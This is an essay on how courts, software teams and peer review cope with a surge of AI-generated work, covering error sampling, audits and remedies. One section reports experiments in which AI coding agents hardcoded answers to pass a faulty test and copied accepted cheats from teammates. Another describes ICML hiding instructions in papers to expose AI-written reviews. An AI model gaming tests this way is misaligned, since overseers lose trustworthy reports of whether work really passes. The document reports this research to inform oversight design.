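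Companies can also add AI reviewers far more easily than Congress can add judges, but the extra capacity may attract extra work. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied Copilot Reviewer, a tool GitHub introduced in February 2025 that comments on proposed changes before a human maintainer decides whether to accept them. After a project adopted the tool, changes written by people got through review faster, but submissions and the maintainers' workload both rose sharply.

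People later submitted fewer changes, while automated accounts kept submitting more. The automated accounts' changes took longer to review, though most of these accounts followed fixed rules and did not use AI. The interviews in *Level Up!* suggest another explanation for part of the pattern: reviewers turn to AI because they already have too much to read. Neither study supports the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume.

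### The same error in three hundred places

Trial judges differ in the mistakes they make, but one AI model may repeat the same mistake in thousands of items. Whether this makes review harder depends on what reviewers do when they find an error.

Suppose a company has 10,000 AI-written changes, 300 of them faulty, and reviewers fully read 500 chosen at random. They will see about 15 faulty ones. If the faults are all different and the reviewers recognise 80 percent of the ones they see, they will catch about 12 and leave about 288.

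Now suppose all 300 changes contain the same fault, and the chance that the reviewers recognise it is again 80 percent. If they recognise it, they can search the rest of the code for it and correct all 300 changes; otherwise all 300 remain faulty, however many the reviewers read. On average 60 faulty changes remain, far fewer than 288, but there is a one-in-five chance that all 300 do. If the reviewers recognise the fault but correct only the copies they read, they will do no better than with 300 different faults.

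An appeal court can correct a repeated error throughout its circuit by publishing an opinion. An unpublished reversal corrects the error in only one case, much like removing a single faulty change from a program. Decisions without reasons would therefore be especially harmful in AI review, because the next reviewer would not know what to search for.

A repeated error can also appear suddenly. Judges join and leave a trial court a few at a time, so its decisions probably contain a similar mix of mistakes from year to year. A company that replaces its AI model may get a new set of mistakes in all its code on the same day, and reviewers who had learned the old model's weaknesses may look in the wrong places.

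### When an accepted fault becomes an example

Producers of AI work can learn what gets past review. Xu and colleagues cite research by Baumann and colleagues (2026), who found that superficial rewriting with AI could manipulate the scores AI reviewers gave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that AI agents can also pick up a forbidden shortcut from each other. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, each counted once for every round it took part in.

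Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong. For a program that adds two numbers, for example, the wrong test might expect 2 + 2 to give 5, so a correct program would fail it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent therefore either submitted correct code that failed the wrong test or reported the problem. A cheating agent might add a line that returns 5 whenever both numbers are 2.

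Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna, whose agents cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. A sentence saying that passing code would be accepted also increased cheating, even when agents read it before anyone had submitted anything. Of the 68 agents who read it then, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 who did not get the sentence.

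The effect varied between models. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also tested whether better review would stop the spread. An AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the next agents could still see the cheats in the record, and 59 of those 172 agents (34 percent) cheated. Vaid doesn't describe a comparison group for this experiment that saw no cheat, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway. In a different experiment, cheating fell only from 96 to 68 percent when agents saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

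Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and they can also see in the record a method that passes the faulty test, which no honest program could pass. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method in the record.

This limits what better review can achieve on its own. Suppose a reviewer stops 99 percent of cheats. If 7 percent of 10,000 submissions are cheats, 7 of the 700 get through. If the rejected ones stay visible and cheating rises to 34 percent, 34 of 3,400 get through. The reviewer is as accurate as before but lets through almost five times as many cheats, and has many more to reject. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

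Appeal courts are partly protected from this kind of spread because a hurried decision is usually unpublished and so does not become a rule for the next case. Code that enters a shared program normally carries no warning that it was reviewed in a hurry, and a warning might not be enough. When Vaid added a note that the record was for information only, cheating by gpt-4.1 agents fell only from 86 to 80 percent.

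Specific warnings worked better, provided they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the system had already accepted it. A reviewer who finds a fault after approval may therefore have to deal with copies of the fault as well as the original.

Vaid's percentages probably don't apply to ordinary programming. Every task contained a test that no program could pass without cheating, whereas most real tests are correct, so agents have less reason to cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating did not always last, either. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others, but when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

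### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, deals with human oversight but doesn't limit how much work each overseer gets. It also applies only to "high-risk" systems. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, these are systems used in product safety and in eight other areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Much AI-written code and research falls outside these areas.

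Article 14 does not apply to anyone yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets it to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight areas, and from 2 August 2028 to those in product safety. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

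The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the makers of these systems to enable overseers to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

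Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to assign its oversight to trained, competent people with enough authority. Naito points out that rules of this kind set out what reviewers must do but not how reviewing capacity is to keep up with the volume. Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers only for biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

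Suppose an employer uses AI to score 2,000 job applications a day, and one trained person can override any score. In an eight-hour day, that person has about 14 seconds to review each application. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, with measures that suit the risks. It does not specify whether 14 seconds is enough, but a regulator could argue that it is too little.

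But the overseer may not have to look at every score. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer under Article 14 is someone who can monitor a system and step in when necessary, and that a person who clicks "approve" on everything without judging it does not qualify. On this reading, the employer could have the overseer spend 12 minutes on each of 40 applications and none on the rest, if that was enough to notice problems and correct them. The Act would then allow triage without specifying how well it has to work.

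Knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. The researchers attributed 45.5 percent of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance to automation bias.

Overloaded overseers may also take the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the legal scholar Fink, who calls such a person a "liability sponge". The paper also warns that requiring people to approve an agent's actions as they happen can delay work so much that the organisation has a reason to reduce oversight. It suggests that the agent should pause only the action awaiting approval and continue with any work that does not depend on it.

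## Checking whether quality has fallen

An overloaded institution can't tell whether its reviews have got worse from how many items it finishes, how many are waiting, or how often its reviewers overturn the original decision. It already has these figures, and will usually look at them first if it suspects a decline.

Throughput and backlog measure speed, so a team that approves everything unread will do very well on both. Sometimes poor decisions add work to the next queue. According to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, the number of veterans waiting for a second look at their benefit claims doubled while the US Department of Veterans Affairs was rushing to clear first decisions. But more first decisions would lead to more requests for a second look even if the quality of the decisions had stayed the same.

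Reversal rates count corrections, but a falling rate doesn't by itself show whether review has become less careful. Suppose a court reverses 130 of 1,000 decisions, and its reversal rate later falls from 13 to 9 percent. The trial judges may have made fewer mistakes. The court may have received the same appeals as before plus 444 hopeless ones, and reversed 130 of 1,444. Or the appeal judges may have read less closely and missed 40 errors they would once have caught. Comparisons between courts are also unreliable. Huang points out that the court with the higher reversal rate may be the more deferential one, if it receives more appeals that deserve to win.

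### When the figure becomes the goal

Some institutions measure quality directly and still get a misleading answer. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides about 100,000 appeals of veterans' benefits decisions a year. Its staff check a random sample of draft decisions and publish the share without errors. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports an "accuracy rate" of 91.9 percent for the newer of two kinds of appeal in fiscal year 2022. Yet when veterans appealed the Board's decisions to court, the court sent back about 80 percent of them, at least in part.

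Both figures could be right. If 8 percent of 100,000 decisions are wrong and veterans mostly appeal those 8,000, the court will send back most of what it sees. But Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) reports that the court sent back nearly three-quarters of the appealed decisions that the Board's own checkers had passed as free of error, which counts against this explanation.

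The checkers recorded only errors they considered "undebatable", whereas the court's most common complaint was that the Board had not explained its findings adequately. Board officials told GAO that this complaint is subjective, and that lawyers often agree to return a case without any judge examining it. This may explain part of the gap. Even so, the Board's published measure was much narrower than what most people would understand by "accuracy". The Board also had a reason to prefer a narrow measure, because its performance figures affected its funding, according to Stanford News.

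Courts have a similar problem with speed. Some appeal courts keep "shame lists" of the opinions that judges have taken longest to finish. Huang quotes Judge Posner's warning that judges who think the world cares only about speed will "speed up, all right", and that their decisions may get worse as a result. Huang adds that publishing reversal rates could lead judges to aim for a particular rate. A judge could reach it by reversing more decisions, whether or not they were wrong.

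A target can mislead even when nobody games it. At the software company that set out to double its merged changes, He et al. found that the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that engineers were not raising the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The count seems to have reflected real output, but it did not measure the loss of human review.

### Reading a random sample again

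The most direct test is to pick finished items at random from the short track and have someone who does not know the first result review each one in full. A reviewer who knows the first result may look for reasons to agree with it. A third person then compares the two results and decides whether any difference is a serious error or a point on which careful reviewers could disagree.

The veterans' board samples draft decisions at random, but its checkers know the result of each decision they check. In fiscal year 2022 they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts of the newer kind. GAO estimated from this that between 1,620 and 2,220 of that year's 23,529 decisions contained an error, although judges may have corrected some errors before the veterans received the decisions. Complaints and appeals can't be used to calculate such a range, because they depend on who chooses to file them.

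A sample with no serious errors can still leave hundreds undetected. Suppose auditors fully review 300 items from a short track of 50,000 and find no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding none (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049). The 95 percent upper limit is therefore about 1 percent, or about 500 serious errors across the track. This assumes that the auditors notice every error in the items they review. If they notice only 80 percent, the limit rises to about 1.25 percent, or 625 errors. Auditors who missed nothing would need a clean sample of about 3,000 items to lower the limit to 0.1 percent, which would take 1,500 hours at half an hour per item.

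Small samples are much better at exposing widespread failure than rare failure. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which AI researchers must explain their AI-assisted work to an auditor without help from AI. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. In Louisiana, where reportedly no judge read the prisoners' petitions, asking the judges what was in a few randomly chosen files might have been enough to expose the problem.

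Comparing two periods takes more cases. Suppose a court wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in its reversal rate from 13 to 9 percent, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The standard formula, in which 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to those two choices, gives the number of decisions it needs from each period:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.13 × 0.87 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 0.04² ≈ 950

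A court with 400 such decisions a year would need more than two years of them from before the change and as many from after it. To detect a fall half as large, from 13 to 11 percent, it would need about 4,100 decisions in each period. Even a clear result would show only that the rate had fallen, not which of the three explanations was right.

### Two reviews of the same item

An institution can also have two sets of reviewers judge the same item without seeing each other's work. This shows how much the result depends on who reviews it.

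The AI conference NeurIPS tested the consistency of its review process in 2014 and again in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second experiment, in which the organisers sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees did not know about the experiment. They disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 percent. If they had accepted the same share of papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on 35.1 percent.

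Disagreement in 2014 had been 25.9 percent, so there was no sign that reviewing had become more arbitrary, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. But the first experiment covered only 166 papers, so its margin of error was nearly 7 points either way, and a moderate change could have gone unnoticed.

The lottery figure is important because careless reviewers can agree very often. Two people who each approve 98 percent of items at random will disagree on only about 4 percent. Reviewers with the same blind spots will also agree. *APRES* (2026), which describes an AI system for evaluating and revising papers, reports that AI reviewers can be significantly more consistent than human committees, and treats this as evidence that they provide a stable signal. But a stable signal isn't necessarily an accurate one, since a program that rejected every paper would be even more consistent.

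Two reviews of the same papers can also give a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. In 2021 one set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. If every flag was justified and the committees noticed problems independently, about 169 papers had ethical problems (23 × 22 / 3), and both sets of committees missed 127 of them. The true number could be very different, because the estimate depends on an overlap of only three papers and some of the flags may have been mistaken. Still, such a small overlap suggests that one committee alone would miss a lot.

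An agency may not welcome this test. GAO made four recommendations to the veterans' board, which rejected only the one to study whether its judges decide consistently.

### Planted errors

Neither test works well for errors that are both rare and serious. If a short track of 50,000 items contains five such errors, a random sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including any of them. Auditors have two better options.

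Auditors can sample where grave errors are most likely. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 items concern passwords or payments, and four of the five grave errors are among them. A random sample of 300 from those 2,000 has a 48 percent chance of including at least one of the four. But the auditors cannot apply the error rate they find there to the other 48,000 items, and they will miss the fifth error.

Their other option is to plant faults. If they hide 50 known faults among the real items and the reviewers catch 40, the catch rate is about 80 percent (the 95 percent interval is 67 to 89 percent). Suppose the reviewers also find 24 real faults of the same kind in that period. The real total was then probably about 30 (24 / 0.8), so about six got through, with a plausible range of three to 12. This works only if the planted faults are about as hard to notice as the real ones. Someone outside the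 review team also has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove each one before it can do harm.

Anthropic ran a test of this type when it hid a dangerous command among its coding agent's ordinary requests. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an older experiment in which experimenters sent journals papers that those journals had recently published. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine papers went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". Because the experimenters used papers that had already passed review, the test showed that a journal could reach opposite verdicts on the same paper, but not which verdict was correct.

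A planted item can also reveal whether a person is doing the reviewing. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. Library Learning Space explains that if a reviewer had an AI model write the review from the paper, the instructions made the model include telltale phrases. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), 398 reviewers broke a promise not to use AI in this way. The conference rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2 percent of all submissions. Reviewers who noticed the instructions, or who used AI in some other way, could have gone undetected. The phrases also showed only that AI had written the reviews, not whether the reviews were good.

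### Random assignment

To measure how much the short track lowers the quality of review, a manager can send a random 5 percent of its items to the full track instead. Random selection tends to make the two groups similar, so a difference in results is unlikely to come from one group having weaker cases. If full-track reviewers correct 6 percent of their items and short-track reviewers correct 2 percent, the extra time probably explains the 4-point difference. The manager still has to check that the extra corrections were right.

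The veterans' board unintentionally ran an experiment of this kind for nearly 15 years. It chose 5 to 10 percent of draft decisions at random for an extra review by staff attorneys, who wrote to the judge if they found a legal error. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the reviewed drafts with the rest, using records of nearly 600,000 cases. If the review had worked, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, or the court should have sent fewer back. Neither rate differed appreciably between the two groups, and the sample was large enough to give precise estimates.

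Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme probably failed because of its design. The same attorneys were supposed both to correct errors and to produce the accuracy rate, and every error they recorded lowered the rate. David Ames, a co-author of the study who had run the office that did the reviews, told Stanford News that the Board was wasting some of its best attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number".

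### Comparison with a unit that escaped the surge

When nobody has assigned work at random, the next best test is to compare an overloaded unit with a similar one that had no surge in work, as Huang did with the appeal courts. Huang describes the surge as luck that researchers can seldom count on.

Software companies can sometimes find a comparison group among their own staff. A study by He and colleagues used 113 developers who never took up the AI tools to estimate how output would have changed anyway. That was reasonable for studying how much people wrote, but it would work less well for studying review, because all the developers relied on the same overloaded reviewers. If code written without AI also got less attention, comparing the two groups would understate the damage to review.

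A company that plans ahead can get a cleaner comparison by introducing AI in some teams several months before others, provided that each team reviews its own work. Choosing the early teams at random makes this a randomised experiment, whereas the keenest teams, if they volunteer, may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Warning signs for a small institution

A court with three judges or a software project with two maintainers may never have enough cases for these comparisons, but its reviewers can still watch for signs that they are reading less closely.

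| Sign | What it may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per item fall | Reviewers are skimming | Items may be shorter or clearer, or reviewers may have better tools. A file left open over lunch adds an hour of apparent reading. |
| Reviewers change few staff or AI recommendations | Reviewers sign whatever arrives | The recommendations may be good. Small changes of wording can make the share look healthy. |
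| More approvals come without comment | Reviewers have stopped looking for faults | A careful reader may find nothing to say, and a careless one can write "looks good". |
| Time from receipt to approval becomes very short | Nobody is reading the items | A quiet week also shortens it. Long times may be mostly waiting. |

Ordinary practice already makes some of these signs hard to interpret. Richman and Reynolds, whom Levy quotes, say that staff attorneys often supply a draft opinion with their memo and that "almost as often" the court adopts it with minor changes. This could be because the staff are excellent or because the judges are inattentive. To find out which, an auditor could mix a few deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones and stop them before the court issued anything.

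At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes approved without comment would not have revealed a problem, because it held steady while the number of changes per reviewer doubled. Review programs wrote about half of the comments, so anyone counting comments to measure human attention would have had to exclude those first. Elapsed time was also misleading, because AI-written changes took longer than comparable ones even as human review declined.

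Bodkin and colleagues warn that figures of this kind, whether steady or worsening, do not prove whether people understand the work. They would use the figures to decide where to look harder, then check the audit results to see whether the figures had pointed to real problems.

### Who should run the audit

People whose work is being audited should not also define the errors and calculate the result, as the case of the veterans' board shows. GAO found that one official worked out the board's accuracy rates and nobody checked the calculation. The board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years examined. Auditors should report to someone who does not gain from a good score, such as a governing board, a funder or a regulator.

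Hiring an outside firm does not make a check independent if the firm needs the institution's money or continued access. Bodkin and colleagues regard mandatory audits, by an auditor the company cannot choose, as a strong safeguard. They would also exclude auditors who had worked on or supervised the item under review, and keep the results out of staff performance reviews so that people have less reason to hide gaps. Nobody has yet tried their scheme at an AI company. A small project could start by exchanging 20 randomly chosen items a month with another project, with each reviewing the other's items without seeing the original verdicts.

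An audit has to include items that nobody flagged, because the missed errors are among them. Appeals, complaints and bug reports contain only the errors someone noticed and had the means to pursue. Nobody had flagged the invented references in accepted NeurIPS papers before GPTZero searched for them. The company had already found more than 50 in papers submitted to another conference, ICLR, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

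The audit should also begin before the surge if possible. Otherwise, as with the default judgments in Los Angeles, the auditors will have no earlier result to compare theirs with.

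## Ways to relieve the load and what each costs

An institution with too much to review can add reviewing time, accept fewer items, make each item quicker to check, or guarantee every item a minimum of attention. The ten reviewers who get 240 items a day have half the time they need to read them all properly. The table shows how much of each remedy it would take to close that gap by itself.

| What changes | What would close the gap | Who bears the cost |
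|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Ten more reviewers | Whoever pays them |
| Intake | 120 fewer items a day | People whose items the team refuses |
| Effort per item | A proper reading in 15 minutes instead of 30 | Producers, who must supply better evidence |
| Minimum per item | Nothing: a two-minute record for every item adds 480 minutes | Items that would otherwise get a longer reading |

Smaller changes can also add up. If the team adds two people, takes a quarter fewer items and spends a fifth less time on each, its twelve reviewers have 4,320 minutes a day, which is enough to read all 180 items properly at 24 minutes each.

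### More judges

Richman and Reynolds see adding judges as the obvious solution. According to Levy, they lean towards adding as many as 150 seats, at a cost of about $1 million each, so that the appeal courts could do without shortcuts. But even with 150 more seats, for a total of 317, the 44,203 appeals filed in the year to June 2026 would come to 139 per seat. That is about the same as in 1978, when the courts had already adopted most of their shortcuts. Returning to the 1950 level of 73 filings per seat would take about 600 judges.

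The best evidence for adding judges is that the Second Circuit's reversals recovered soon after four new judges arrived in 1998. But Howell's study of state courts found no clear effect of extra judges on reversals in published cases.

Some judges fear there would not be enough good candidates to fill more judgeships. Levy thinks Richman and Reynolds answer this well, since there were 5,600 lawyers for every appeal judgeship in 2010, up from 4,205 in 1960. Levy takes more seriously the worry that larger courts may contradict themselves. In a small court, every judge can read colleagues' opinions before publication and point out conflicts. More than two-thirds of appeal judges told a federal commission that a court can work as a single unit only up to somewhere between 11 and 17 judges. Congress could create more courts instead, but they would disagree with each other more often, and the Supreme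 Court already leaves many such disagreements unresolved.

Levy's main objection is that Richman and Reynolds do not explain why Congress or judges would come to support new appeal judgeships. Congress last created one in 1990, and Richman and Reynolds themselves report that many judges lobbied against more. The regional courts still had 167 judgeships in 2026, so Levy's pessimism has held up so far.

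Levy prefers changes that the courts can make without Congress:

- **Specialised staff attorneys.** Someone who handles mainly immigration or sentencing appeals should get better at spotting errors and cases that need argument.
- **Longer service.** Staff attorneys in the First Circuit stay for at least several years, while many in the Fourth have terms of only one or two.
- **Blind voting.** In some circuits, the judges on a panel vote one after another. If they have twelve cases, each judge votes first on four, sees one colleague's vote on four, and sees both colleagues' votes on the other four. Levy would have each judge vote without seeing the others' votes.
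- **Earlier semi-retirement.** A judge who takes senior status but keeps working half-time frees a seat, so the court gets one and a half judges instead of one. This works only if someone fills the seat, and 16 were vacant when Levy wrote.

Richman and Reynolds object that judges may check expert staff less closely. Levy expects the experts' better work to outweigh this but has no data. Blind voting seems the safest of the four changes, because it does not depend on the judges' trust in anyone. It may slow the court a little, because judges would no longer see a colleague's vote, which can prompt them to get on with a case. Software teams could copy it by hiding the first reviewer's approval until the second has decided.

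Extra capacity gives lasting relief only if the load doesn't grow much. Judges added in 2011 would still help, because appeal filings have fallen since then, but a software company whose load doubles every 28 months would soon have to hire again.

### Fees, bans and length limits

Courts cannot turn away the public, but they can restrict people who misuse them. In November 2026, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal told its clerk to reject further filings from a disbarred lawyer unless a lawyer in good standing signed them. Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, reports that the disbarred lawyer had filed more than 70 documents with a trial court since April 2025, many of them AI-generated. The court called such filing "a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice".

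Florida courts had used the same sanction before. *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*, an article from the law firm RumbergerKirk, describes a case in which the Third District also dismissed the litigant's existing appeals. In another case, from May 2026, a court banned a litigant for misleading arguments and false citations. The court also found that disability law gave the litigant no right to use AI, according to *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI* (Perez, 2026).

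A ban takes very little work for the court to enforce, because a clerk only has to look for a signature. If each of the 70 documents took half an hour to read, a ban on the next 70 would save 35 hours, and the other side's lawyers would save time too. But bans can do little about the rise in unrepresented cases that Shah and Levy measured, because most of those cases presumably come from people who file only one or two.

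A lawyer's signature does not guarantee a readable document, either. Two months earlier, the same court had called a family lawyer's motion "AI slop" and warned that "busy courts can drown in a flood of filings". Wilkins (2026) reports in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* that the lawyer denied using AI to write court filings. Policing bad filings can also create a lot of reading. Colliander (2026) reports in *Domstol sågade advokatens ”AI-skräp* that the lawyer, given a chance to explain, sent 82 pages. The court then referred the lawyer to the state bar for possible discipline.

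Requiring a lawyer's signature on every appeal would save a court far more time, but it would also shut out many more appeals that deserve to win. Suppose 500 people without lawyers want to appeal, and 20 of them deserve to win. If only 50 of the 500 can find a lawyer to sign, the court receives 450 fewer appeals. If lawyers choose clients without regard to merit, 18 of the 20 good appeals are lost. If lawyers are good at recognising strong cases, perhaps ten are. The court would see only the smaller caseload, since nobody records the appeals that people never file.

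Individual bans avoid most of this harm because they depend on what someone has already done. But a banned person who cannot afford a lawyer has no way to bring a good claim later.

Courts also have milder options. Florida's courts have had a single standard for certifying AI use since 15 June 2026, under a rule change by the Florida Supreme Court (2026). It covers both lawyers and unrepresented people, and penalties for a false certification range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, according to Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida creates statewide standard for artificial intelligence certification* (2026). In Canada, BC Provincial Court only asks people to check AI material carefully before they file it, in its *Guidance on using AI to prepare for court*. Guidance doesn't keep anyone from using the courts, but the people who most need help from AI may be the least able to check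 its output.

British Columbia's Court of Appeal has taken another approach, accepting the filing without answering all of it. In an October 2026 ruling in a case where a party without a lawyer had used AI, Justice Susan Griffin called judges "a limited human resource". She wrote that judges must concentrate on the legally relevant issues and will not always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument is baseless (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). This protects the court's time without excluding anyone, but a person whose argument gets no answer cannot tell whether the judge rejected it or missed it.

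Fees and length limits apply to everyone, and patent offices have long experience with them. Naito notes that the European Patent Office charges extra for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. (A claim defines one piece of what the patent would protect.) After the office introduced its current claim fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. In places that charge for claims but hardly for length, applications have grown longer for two decades. An AI system can now shorten a document to fit almost any limit, so a page limit may lead to denser pages.

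A fee is also hardest on people with little money, however good their case is. A length limit is fairer in this respect because it costs nothing to obey, but it causes trouble for people with complicated cases.

### Running fewer agents

An AI developer or a company that uses AI agents can limit how much work its agents produce without denying anyone a hearing. The simplest rule is that an agent may start a new change only when a reviewer has finished reviewing an earlier one. If the ten reviewers can properly read 120 changes a day, the agents produce 120. The company can also drop the least useful work before anyone spends time on it, whereas a court must at least open a filing to see what it is.

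The company loses whatever the other 120 changes would have been worth. If they were small conveniences, it loses little. If the agents look for security flaws, slowing them leaves some flaws undiscovered until an attacker finds them. A rival that does not wait for its reviewers may also release products sooner. These losses fall mainly on the company that chose to limit its output, unlike the losses from a filing ban.

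### Evidence that is cheap to check

Reviewers can save time without reading less carefully if the producer supplies evidence that takes much less work to check than to produce. When an AI agent claims to have fixed a bug, it can include a test that fails on the old version of the program and passes on the new one. A reviewer can run the test on both versions in a minute. The reviewer still has to consider whether the fix broke anything else, because the test does not rule that out.

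A court could ask that briefs link to every decision they cite and quote the sentence they rely on. A clerk could then quickly see whether each decision exists and contains those words, though somebody would still have to judge whether it supports the argument. A signed promise that all the citations are real helps only if the threat of punishment makes people more careful, because checking the promise still means looking up every citation.

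The best evidence of this kind is a proof that a computer can check. Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a program introduced in 2013 that verifies each step of a proof written in its language. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result. Because Lean checks each contribution, people who have never met can work on parts of the same proof.

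OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts produced by an AI system, covering 372 mathematics problems, on 6 October 2026. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* page.

Suppose a specialist needs 40 hours to check one manuscript by hand, but only two hours if Lean has already checked the proof. Checking all 722 by hand would take 28,880 hours. If half of them came with proof code that Lean had checked, the total would fall to about 15,200 hours, nearly all spent on the half without code. A journal could reasonably ask for proof code before assigning a referee, and an AI system could often write the code.

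The three withdrawals do not give an error rate because nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts in a day. But Lean rejects sign errors, provided the code covers the steps that contain them.

### What a checked proof leaves to people

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a technology company's review of ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, explains what can still go wrong. Someone writing in Lean can put the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, and everything built on that step then rests on a gap. A writer can also add assumptions, or use commands that hand part of the checking to other software. A program can search for all of these. The ten main files contained no such gaps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones.

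The remaining risk is that the proof is correct but proves the wrong statement. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone translated "primes" as "odd numbers", Lean would accept a one-line proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Real mistakes are harder to see. For instance, Lean's natural numbers do not go below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula that uses subtraction may not mean what its author intended. Lean cannot detect this kind of error, which noze calls "a theorem that is true and off target". A person who knows the subject has to compare the original problem with the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

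The same division of labour applies to software. A computer can check a proof that a program has a certain security property, but people have to choose the property. Writing such proofs by hand has been extremely laborious. The best-known example, for the core of an operating system called seL4, took 20 person-years. An AI system that writes the proofs could greatly reduce that work.

Suppose an AI system proves that a program built from a library, running one task at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. Reviewers then don't need to search the code for such crashes under those conditions. But the proof does not cover larger inputs, programs that run several tasks at once, or wrong results that don't cause a crash. A reviewer still has to decide whether these limits matter for how a company uses the library.

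A proof of this type would not have caught the password-reset fault in the earlier example, because a link that works twice causes no memory error. Someone would have had to think of requiring that each link work only once, and then state that requirement correctly. Checked proofs therefore move people's effort from reading the code to deciding what it must do. This saves a lot of effort when the requirement is short and clear. It helps much less with a legal argument or a research proposal, because nobody can formally state in advance what would make it good.

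### Limiting the flow without judging the content

Naito proposed Flow-by-Flow in August 2026 for work that a computer cannot check, such as patent applications and most papers. Screening items by their content either takes expert reviewers' time or relies on an AI system that may be wrong, so Naito would use only features that anyone can count.

The scheme gives each submission a score. For each feature, such as words, claims or references, an office divides the submission's count by the median for past submissions in the field. It replaces any result below 1 with 1 and multiplies the results together:

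S = max(1, *x*₁)^*w*₁ × max(1, *x*₂)^*w*₂ × ...

Here *x* is the ratio for a feature and *w* is its weight, which the office would estimate from records of how long reviews take. If all weights are 1, an application with three times the median number of claims, twice the median length and half the median number of references scores 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The references count as 1 rather than 0.5, so the short list does not lower the score.

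Ordinary submissions go straight into the queue, up to a limit for each person. The others require a wait first. In Naito's example, someone has to wait at an office that checks identity, for a base time multiplied by the score divided by the threshold. If the threshold is 2 and the base time is two hours, the application that scored 6 requires a six-hour wait. Naito prefers a wait to a fee because a fee high enough to trouble a rich company would exclude many other people. Each submission needs a separate wait, even if there are 100,000 of them.

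Finally, the office caps the hours its reviewers spend, for example at 100 a week, and carries over whatever they do not finish. Reviewers never have to rush, but the queue can grow. If the submissions that get in each week need 130 hours of review, the backlog grows by 30 hours a week.

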